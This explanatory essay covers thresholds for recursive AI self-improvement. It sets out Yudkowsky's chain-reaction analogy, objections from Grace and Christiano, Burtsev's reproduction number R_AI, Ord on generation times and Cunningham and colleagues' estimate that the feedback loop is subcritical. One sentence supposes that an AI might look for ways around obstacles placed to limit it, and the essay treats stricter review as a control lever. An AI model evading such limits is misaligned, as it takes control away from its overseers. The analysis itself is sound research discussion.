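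The idea of a threshold for machines that build machines is older than the field of AI. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on when AI systems can improve themselves, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann on it. He thought a machine with fewer than some minimum number of parts could build only machines simpler than itself, while one above the minimum could build machines as complex as itself or more so. He never defined the threshold precisely, and it concerns the quality of each successor, whereas m is the average number of successors.

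### The comparison with a chain reaction

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate about the future of AI that thousands of blog readers followed. The economist Robin Hanson, who expected gradual change like the spread of farming or industry, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky retold the start-up of Chicago Pile-1 and stressed how differently a pile behaves when its neutron multiplication factor, k, is 0.9994 and when it is 1.0006. He then imagined viewing a self-improving AI from a long way back and asked, "What is the AI's average neutron multiplication factor?"

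Yudkowsky did not expect AI to improve with the smooth, calculable growth of a nuclear pile, because each improvement has to be a new invention. A neutron can split one nucleus after another in the same way, but a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Some readers thought the comparison weakened his case, because Fermi had a theory that predicted the layer at which k would pass one and Yudkowsky had offered none.

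In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) described k as the "return on investment" for neutrons and asked what the return on intelligence might be when an AI works on improving itself. He sketched three scenarios.

In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below one. Each further step in performance needs exponentially more computing, so w units of work return only log w units. If w is 1,000, the first return is 6.908 units. Reinvesting it raises the return to 6.915, and more rounds add almost nothing. One extra unit of work returns about a thousandth of a unit, so k is about 0.001.

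In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above one. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades by reinvesting its output, and AI would gradually raise the growth rate. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Hanson, but warns that Hanson had not confirmed it. The estimate of k is shaky, though, because it depends on the generation time as well as the growth rate. Growth of 3% a year means k = 1.03 if returns arrive after one year and k = 1.8 if they take twenty.

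In the third scenario, the "intelligence explosion", k is far above one for the quick returns alone. An AI rewrites its own software or acquires more computers without waiting for new chip factories. Software improvements correspond to prompt neutrons, and factories to delayed ones.

Yudkowsky writes in a footnote, "No argument by analogy is intended", and then explains where the comparison fails. An AI might look for ways around an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks do not try to push a cadmium rod back out. He also doubted that anybody knew enough about thinking machines to make predictions like Fermi's, so by his own account k was a way of posing the question.

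### Objections to the comparison

Nuclear history can make the comparison seem stronger than it is. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, distinguishes two abrupt changes. First, a single pile can go from nearly inert to highly reactive, which is what Yudkowsky had in mind. Second, the power of explosives jumped. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective.

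The chain-reaction threshold explains hardly any of the jump in explosive power. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first bomb. Grace calculates that even if bombs had grown steadily stronger over those years, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the historical rate. The jump came from changing to a different source of energy, and she sees no obvious counterpart in AI. Her argument leaves open whether self-improvement has a threshold, but it means the bomb is not evidence that crossing one would be abrupt.

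In 2021 Yudkowsky argued the point again with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano held that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that even in a simple model, multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to hugely different results.

Values of k just below and just above one lead to different outcomes, but the gap takes about a thousand generations to become large. That is about a second for prompt neutrons in a graphite pile, but five centuries for AI if each generation takes half a year. Crossing the threshold is therefore not enough to make the change sudden. k also has to move quickly from just below one to well above it. Yudkowsky expected such a jump because humans went from mediocre thinkers to builders of AI in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

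A reader of that exchange raised a more basic difficulty. In a pile, the fuel and its arrangement fix k, and the neutrons multiply. Adding neutrons does not change k, at least until the pile heats up. The simplest models of self-improvement have only one variable, intelligence, which both sets k and grows. The reader suggested fire as a better comparison, because a fire produces the heat that keeps it burning.

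Because of this objection, a model of capability needs an assumption about how k changes, whereas a Galton–Watson process has a fixed m. If k rises with capability, a system above some level improves faster than exponentially, much as a population of collaborating units starts growing rapidly above a critical size. If k falls with capability, growth slows as the system improves.

### A reproduction number for improvements

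The clearest attempt to define such a number is Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). It avoids the one-variable problem by separating the level of capability, which corresponds to nuclear fuel, from a small lead over that level, which corresponds to the neutrons.

His measure of capability, x, records how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become, on a logarithmic scale. Halving the cost of every task raises x by 0.69. The speed of progress, v, is the rate at which x rises, and it is the product of three factors. The first is the baseline productivity of the people and computers involved. The second falls as x rises, because the easy improvements run out. The third rises with the systems' capability a time τ earlier, because improvements take time to become better research tools.

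The model has two slopes. The hardening h is the proportional loss of speed per unit of extra capability. (Burtsev uses a different symbol for h, which here already stands for the offspring variance.) The gain g is the proportional increase in speed per unit of extra capability a time τ earlier. It is the product g = χa, where a is the gain if researchers could use everything the AI contributes, and χ is the fraction of a that remains after testing, review, training and release. A system that works without supervision can have a low χ if most of its output fails the tests, and a system whose work people check can have a high χ.

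Suppose that a lucky discovery puts a laboratory a small distance ξ ahead of where it would otherwise be. Its remaining problems are now harder, which slows it by the fraction hξ. Its tools are also better, by an amount that depends on the lead it had a time τ ago. The lead therefore changes at the rate

−vh ξ(t) + vg ξ(t − τ)

Now imagine a population whose members die at rate vh and have offspring at rate vg, with each newborn taking a time τ to mature. Its expected size obeys the same equation. A mature member lives for 1/(vh) years on average, so it leaves vg/(vh) = g/h offspring. This ratio is the recursive reproduction number:

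R_AI = χa/h

Burtsev proves that a small lead grows if R_AI is above one and dies away if it is below.

Hardening thus takes the place of death. The discovery remains known, but the advantage it gave fades because the laboratory has used up one of the easier improvements. Its remaining problems are harder, so for a while it moves more slowly than it would have without the discovery. If h were zero, every lead would last for ever, and any feedback at all would make it grow, just as a population of immortals grows at any birth rate above zero.

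R_AI does not depend on v. More money, computers or researchers speed up the loss and the gain by the same factor, so in this model they make progress faster without moving it across the threshold. A complete halt to research sets v to zero, which freezes a lead at its current size and leaves R_AI unchanged. The closest counterpart to a cadmium rod is a lower χ, for instance through stricter review of what AI systems contribute. In practice, Burtsev notes, reviewers and equipment can become bottlenecks as research speeds up, and χ, and therefore R_AI, would then depend on v.

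### How fast a small lead grows

A lead that grows like e^(γt) has to satisfy

γ + vh = vg e^(−γτ)

With a delay of half a year, a damping rate vh of one per year and R_AI = 1.1, the growth rate γ is about 0.065 per year, so a lead grows by 14% in two years and doubles in about 11. If R_AI is 0.9 instead, the lead shrinks by 13% in two years and halves in about ten. Either two-year change would be very hard to detect in the output of a real laboratory.

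| Damping rate vh, per year | Doubling time at R_AI = 1.1 | Doubling time at R_AI = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73 years | 7.6 years |
| 1 | 10.7 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 4.4 years | 0.59 years |
| Without limit | 3.6 years | 0.5 years |

Faster research shortens the doubling time, but only up to a point. As vh grows without limit, γ approaches

ln R_AI / τ

which is the growth rate of a branching process. If research is very fast, each unit of lead does all its work almost at once, and the result comes back after exactly τ. The lead is therefore multiplied by R_AI every τ years, as the expected size of a Galton–Watson population is multiplied by m in every generation. After a time t it has grown by R_AI to the power t/τ, which is the same as growth at the rate ln R_AI/τ. Only a higher R_AI or a shorter delay can push it further.

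These figures assume v is fixed, but a laboratory above the threshold also speeds up. With constant effort, the speed in the example would double in roughly nine years, and the damping rate would double with it. The doubling times in the table therefore apply only at a given moment.

### When hardening catches up

R_AI need not stay above one. Burtsev supposes that a given approach to AI has a ceiling, which he places at x = 1, and that hardening increases without limit as x approaches it. In his example h = 2/(1 − x), so

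R_AI = aχ(1 − x)/2

The fraction χ starts at one half and rises towards one as capability grows, while 1 − x falls. R_AI can therefore rise for a time and then fall. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 on the scale and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8, and computes when the system reaches each level for several values of a.

| a | Highest R_AI | Years to the AGI level | Years to the ASI level |
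|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Feedback matters even well below the threshold. In the second row R_AI never gets above 0.18, yet the system reaches the ASI level 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. In the third row R_AI is above one only while x is between about 0.11 and 0.30, before the system reaches either level. The system keeps the lead it gains during that period and reaches both levels much sooner.

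Burtsev set the 24 years in the first row to match expert surveys that put AGI around 2050, and he says nobody has measured a, χ or the shape of the hardening, so none of the dates is a forecast. The ceiling is also an assumption. A new kind of AI system might raise it, which would lower h and increase R_AI at once, so there could be several episodes of amplification.

Here, growth itself lowers R_AI, as it lowered the multiplication factor in Godiva. In the earlier example of steadily worsening conditions, m fell over time regardless of growth.

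Laboratories also learn from each other, so R_AI for a single laboratory may be misleading. Suppose each of three laboratories reproduces 0.7 of a small lead through its own work and 0.2 of any lead held by each of the others. Each laboratory alone is well below the threshold of one. If all three are equally far ahead, each reproduces 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1 times that lead, so together they are above the threshold. This is the largest-eigenvalue rule for several types, with each laboratory as a type.

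Burtsev compares three invented arrangements of this sort. Closed laboratories with strong internal feedback take 6.1 years to get from the AGI level to the ASI level. An open group that shares its advances takes 2.8 years, with 20% less research effort and every member below the threshold. Rival blocs with 20% more effort and slower exchange take 4.5 years. This ranking depends on how much and how quickly he assumes each arrangement shares, so it is not evidence that openness is faster in reality. The comparison does show that measuring feedback inside one company would not settle whether the whole industry is above one.

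### A fixed generation time rules out infinite growth

Many economic models of AI research predict more dramatic growth than any branching process. They typically set the growth of capability A proportional to a power of A, and if the power is above one, A becomes infinite at a definite date. In Burtsev's equation, the speed of research also becomes infinite at a definite date if the delay is zero and g and h are constant. With R_AI = 1.1 and an initial damping rate of one per year, this takes ten years.

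Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, attributes the infinity to the missing delay. He borrows the term "generation time" from the study of populations, epidemics and chain reactions for the time one trip round the feedback loop takes. If that time is fixed, only finitely many trips can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite.

For example, suppose that each trip adds A² to A. Starting from one, successive generations have

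1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442

In the corresponding smooth model, A grows at the rate A² per generation time and reaches infinity after one generation, when the stepwise version has reached 2. The stepwise version grows like a double exponential, faster than any ordinary exponential, but stays finite at every generation.

The same happens in Burtsev's model when the half-year delay is restored. After ten years the speed is a little over twice its starting value, whereas without the delay it was infinite. In the long run the speed grows exponentially at the rate ln R_AI/τ. Since x is the logarithm of efficiency, efficiency grows as a double exponential.

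The conclusion applies even more strongly to a Galton–Watson process. With a finite m and a fixed generation time, the expected population grows exactly exponentially, because the average number of offspring per individual does not depend on the size of the population. AI capability can grow faster than exponentially, since each round of improvement may add proportionally more than the last.

A can reach infinity by a definite date only if the generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. When generation times shrink like this, A reaches infinity in finite time as long as it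 grows without bound, however slowly. If they shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, their total is infinite, and A cannot reach infinity in finite time however much it gains per generation.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Redesigning the software around an AI model may take seconds, but training a better model takes months and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. The quick loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so he expects the gains from them alone to run out. He finds it plausible that growth would first speed up as machines replace human researchers, then become a faster exponential once the generation time reaches its minimum, and finally level off.

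Real laboratories may not have distinct generations, because many improvements overlap. Ord checked this case with a smooth equation that has a fixed delay, like Burtsev's, and it cannot reach infinity either. Still, the difference between finite and infinite growth may not matter much, because the theorem rules out an infinite value without limiting how abrupt finite growth can be. In the example above, A went from one to over three million in six numbers, and anyone living through five such generations would hardly care that the sixth was also finite.

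### How strong the feedback is now

An estimate of the strength of the loop appeared in September 2026. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI systems could keep accelerating their own progress with human labour and computing power held constant. Their threshold is a product of three responses:

- how much algorithms improve for each 1% of extra research effort;
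- how much effective research effort rises when AI systems become more capable;
- how much more capable AI systems become for each 1% gain in algorithms.

The growth rate rises by itself if the product is above one, while below one progress continues but slows down unless people add resources. The product equals R_AI if x in Burtsev's model is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing a given capability requires). The hardening is then one minus the response of new discoveries to past ones, and the gain is the rest of the loop.

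For the first response, Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of one. For the third, they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, and get 6.5. For the product of the three to reach one, the second must be at least 1/6.5, so one more index point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

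They then compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, with its later model Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of this period, studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. By the end, Anthropic's staff reported working about four times as fast. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. With these figures, the product of the three responses is a little under 0.6, so the process is subcritical.

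They call the calculation very rough. The table shows what happens to it when one input changes at a time.

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Gain achieved per point |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% |
| Staff became twice as fast, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 19% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows tenfold a year | 32% | 9% |

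The second row may be nearer the truth than the first, because Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. Self-reports tend to be too favourable, and engineers' work is only part of research. The third row is an extreme version of their view that the return per point has been rising. The tenfold figure in the fourth row is another published estimate they list. The last row is hypothetical, but OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so effort may well be growing faster than threefold. With two of the five rows above the threshold, the evidence favours a value below one but does not rule out a value above it.

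Even a product above one might not last. Suppose that training a model has two stages that cost the same, and AI speeds up only one of them. However good it becomes at that stage, the total cost can fall by at most half, and progress stalls until AI also improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary speedups "growth spurts". They also expect AI to speed up work that is easy to check, such as making software run faster, before it speeds up the search for new ideas. Progress could also stall if experiments need more computers than anybody can build.

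The 0.6 leaves out one loop, in which better AI earns money that pays for more computers, which are then used to make better AI. With this loop included, the relevant number is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of such responses instead of the product. That eigenvalue can be above one even when the algorithmic loop alone is below one. The loop through computers is slower because it depends on manufacturing and construction.

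### Does the threshold carry over?

The threshold at one applies to a small lead, which follows the same equation as the expected size of a population, but not to the level of capability. A subcritical population shrinks, whereas capability keeps rising when R_AI is below 1, and may rise quickly if people put in a lot of effort. In the first row of Burtsev's table there is no feedback, and the system still reaches both levels.

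A more troublesome objection is that capability has no natural unit. People can count offspring, so everybody agrees whether m is above one, but for capability the answer can depend on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings. Because Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of winning.

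Whether R_AI is above one depends on the scale used to measure progress, so a claim about R_AI has no definite meaning without a scale. If the cost of research tasks halves every year, x rises at a constant speed, which corresponds to R_AI = 1. But the number of tasks a fixed budget can pay for doubles every year, so on that scale the same laboratory is accelerating and would count as supercritical. Burtsev and Cunningham's group both avoid this ambiguity by choosing one scale and keeping to it, and the logarithm of cost is a sensible choice. An R_AI above one then means that progress on that scale is speeding up. Ord's result is less sensitive to the choice, because a quantity that becomes infinite at some date also does so on a logarithmic scale.

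### Slow growth near the threshold

The formula for γ supports this result directly, and the 11-year doubling time is an example of it. But R_AI may not stay near one for long. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is strengthening, and a new generation of systems could move R_AI from 0.6 to well above one at once. A model with constant R_AI can't rule that out. It does show that a slow start would be normal if R_AI rises slowly, so a slow start isn't evidence that R_AI is below the threshold.

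Fast progress isn't evidence of being above the threshold either. Hardening means that each improvement takes more work, not necessarily more calendar time. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up despite hardening, because more people contribute in parallel and build on shared results. The number of researchers and chips behind AI has been growing about threefold a year. That growth alone could make test scores rise at an accelerating rate, so finding R_AI requires the separate measurements that Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish.

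### Totals and head starts

The formula for expected total progeny, 1/(1 − m), has an exact counterpart in Burtsev's equation. If R_AI is below one, the total lead from a one-off discovery, added up over all the time it lasts, is 1/(1 − R_AI) times what it would be without feedback. That is two and a half times when R_AI is 0.6 and ten times when it is 0.9. If R_AI changes while the lead fades, the formula is only approximate.

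The permanent head start of lucky lines also carries over to AI, as a lead in time. If two separate laboratories follow the same path with constant effort, one six months behind the other, the gap stays at six months whether R_AI is above or below one, because the equation doesn't depend on the date. The gap in capability is roughly the progress the leader makes in six months. It widens above the threshold, because the leader keeps speeding up, and narrows below it. The comparison with lucky lines fails if the lagging laboratory can copy the leader, which is common in AI research. The two laboratories should then be modelled as one linked system.

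### Extinction becomes a wait

The extinction probability q has no direct counterpart here, because AI capability, unlike a population, cannot reach zero and stay there. A useful method remains available after the project that found it has ended, and human researchers keep producing new ones regardless of what AI contributes. Burtsev's equation is deterministic, so a lead that starts above the threshold always grows.

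If we treat each improvement as an individual and the further improvements it makes possible as its offspring, a single chain of improvements can die out even when the average number of offspring is above one. For example, researchers may try an idea, find two refinements, and then find nothing further. But new chains keep starting, so this is a supercritical process with a steady source, in which a lasting chain eventually begins and only the timing is uncertain.

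Suppose each improvement leads to 1.1 others on average, a generation lasts half a year, and human researchers start 100 new chains of improvements each generation. If an improvement leads to either two others or none, a chain has a probability of 0.18 of never dying out, so about 18 lasting chains start in the first generation. If instead one improvement in a hundred is a breakthrough that leads to 110 others, and the rest lead to none, the average is still 1.1 but the probability falls to about 0.0018. The first lasting chain then takes nearly six generations to appear on average, or about three years, and its date is hard to predict.

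These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has counted the offspring of improvements. Counting them would be hard because, as *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* points out, discoveries differ too much to share a common unit. The chains are probably not independent either, since a shortage of computers would delay them all at once. The length of the wait depends on whether progress comes from many small refinements or from a few rare breakthroughs. If it comes from rare breakthroughs, a laboratory slightly above the threshold could spend several years watching its chains of improvements die out. Until one lasted, each improvement in them would appear to lead to about 0.9 others on average.
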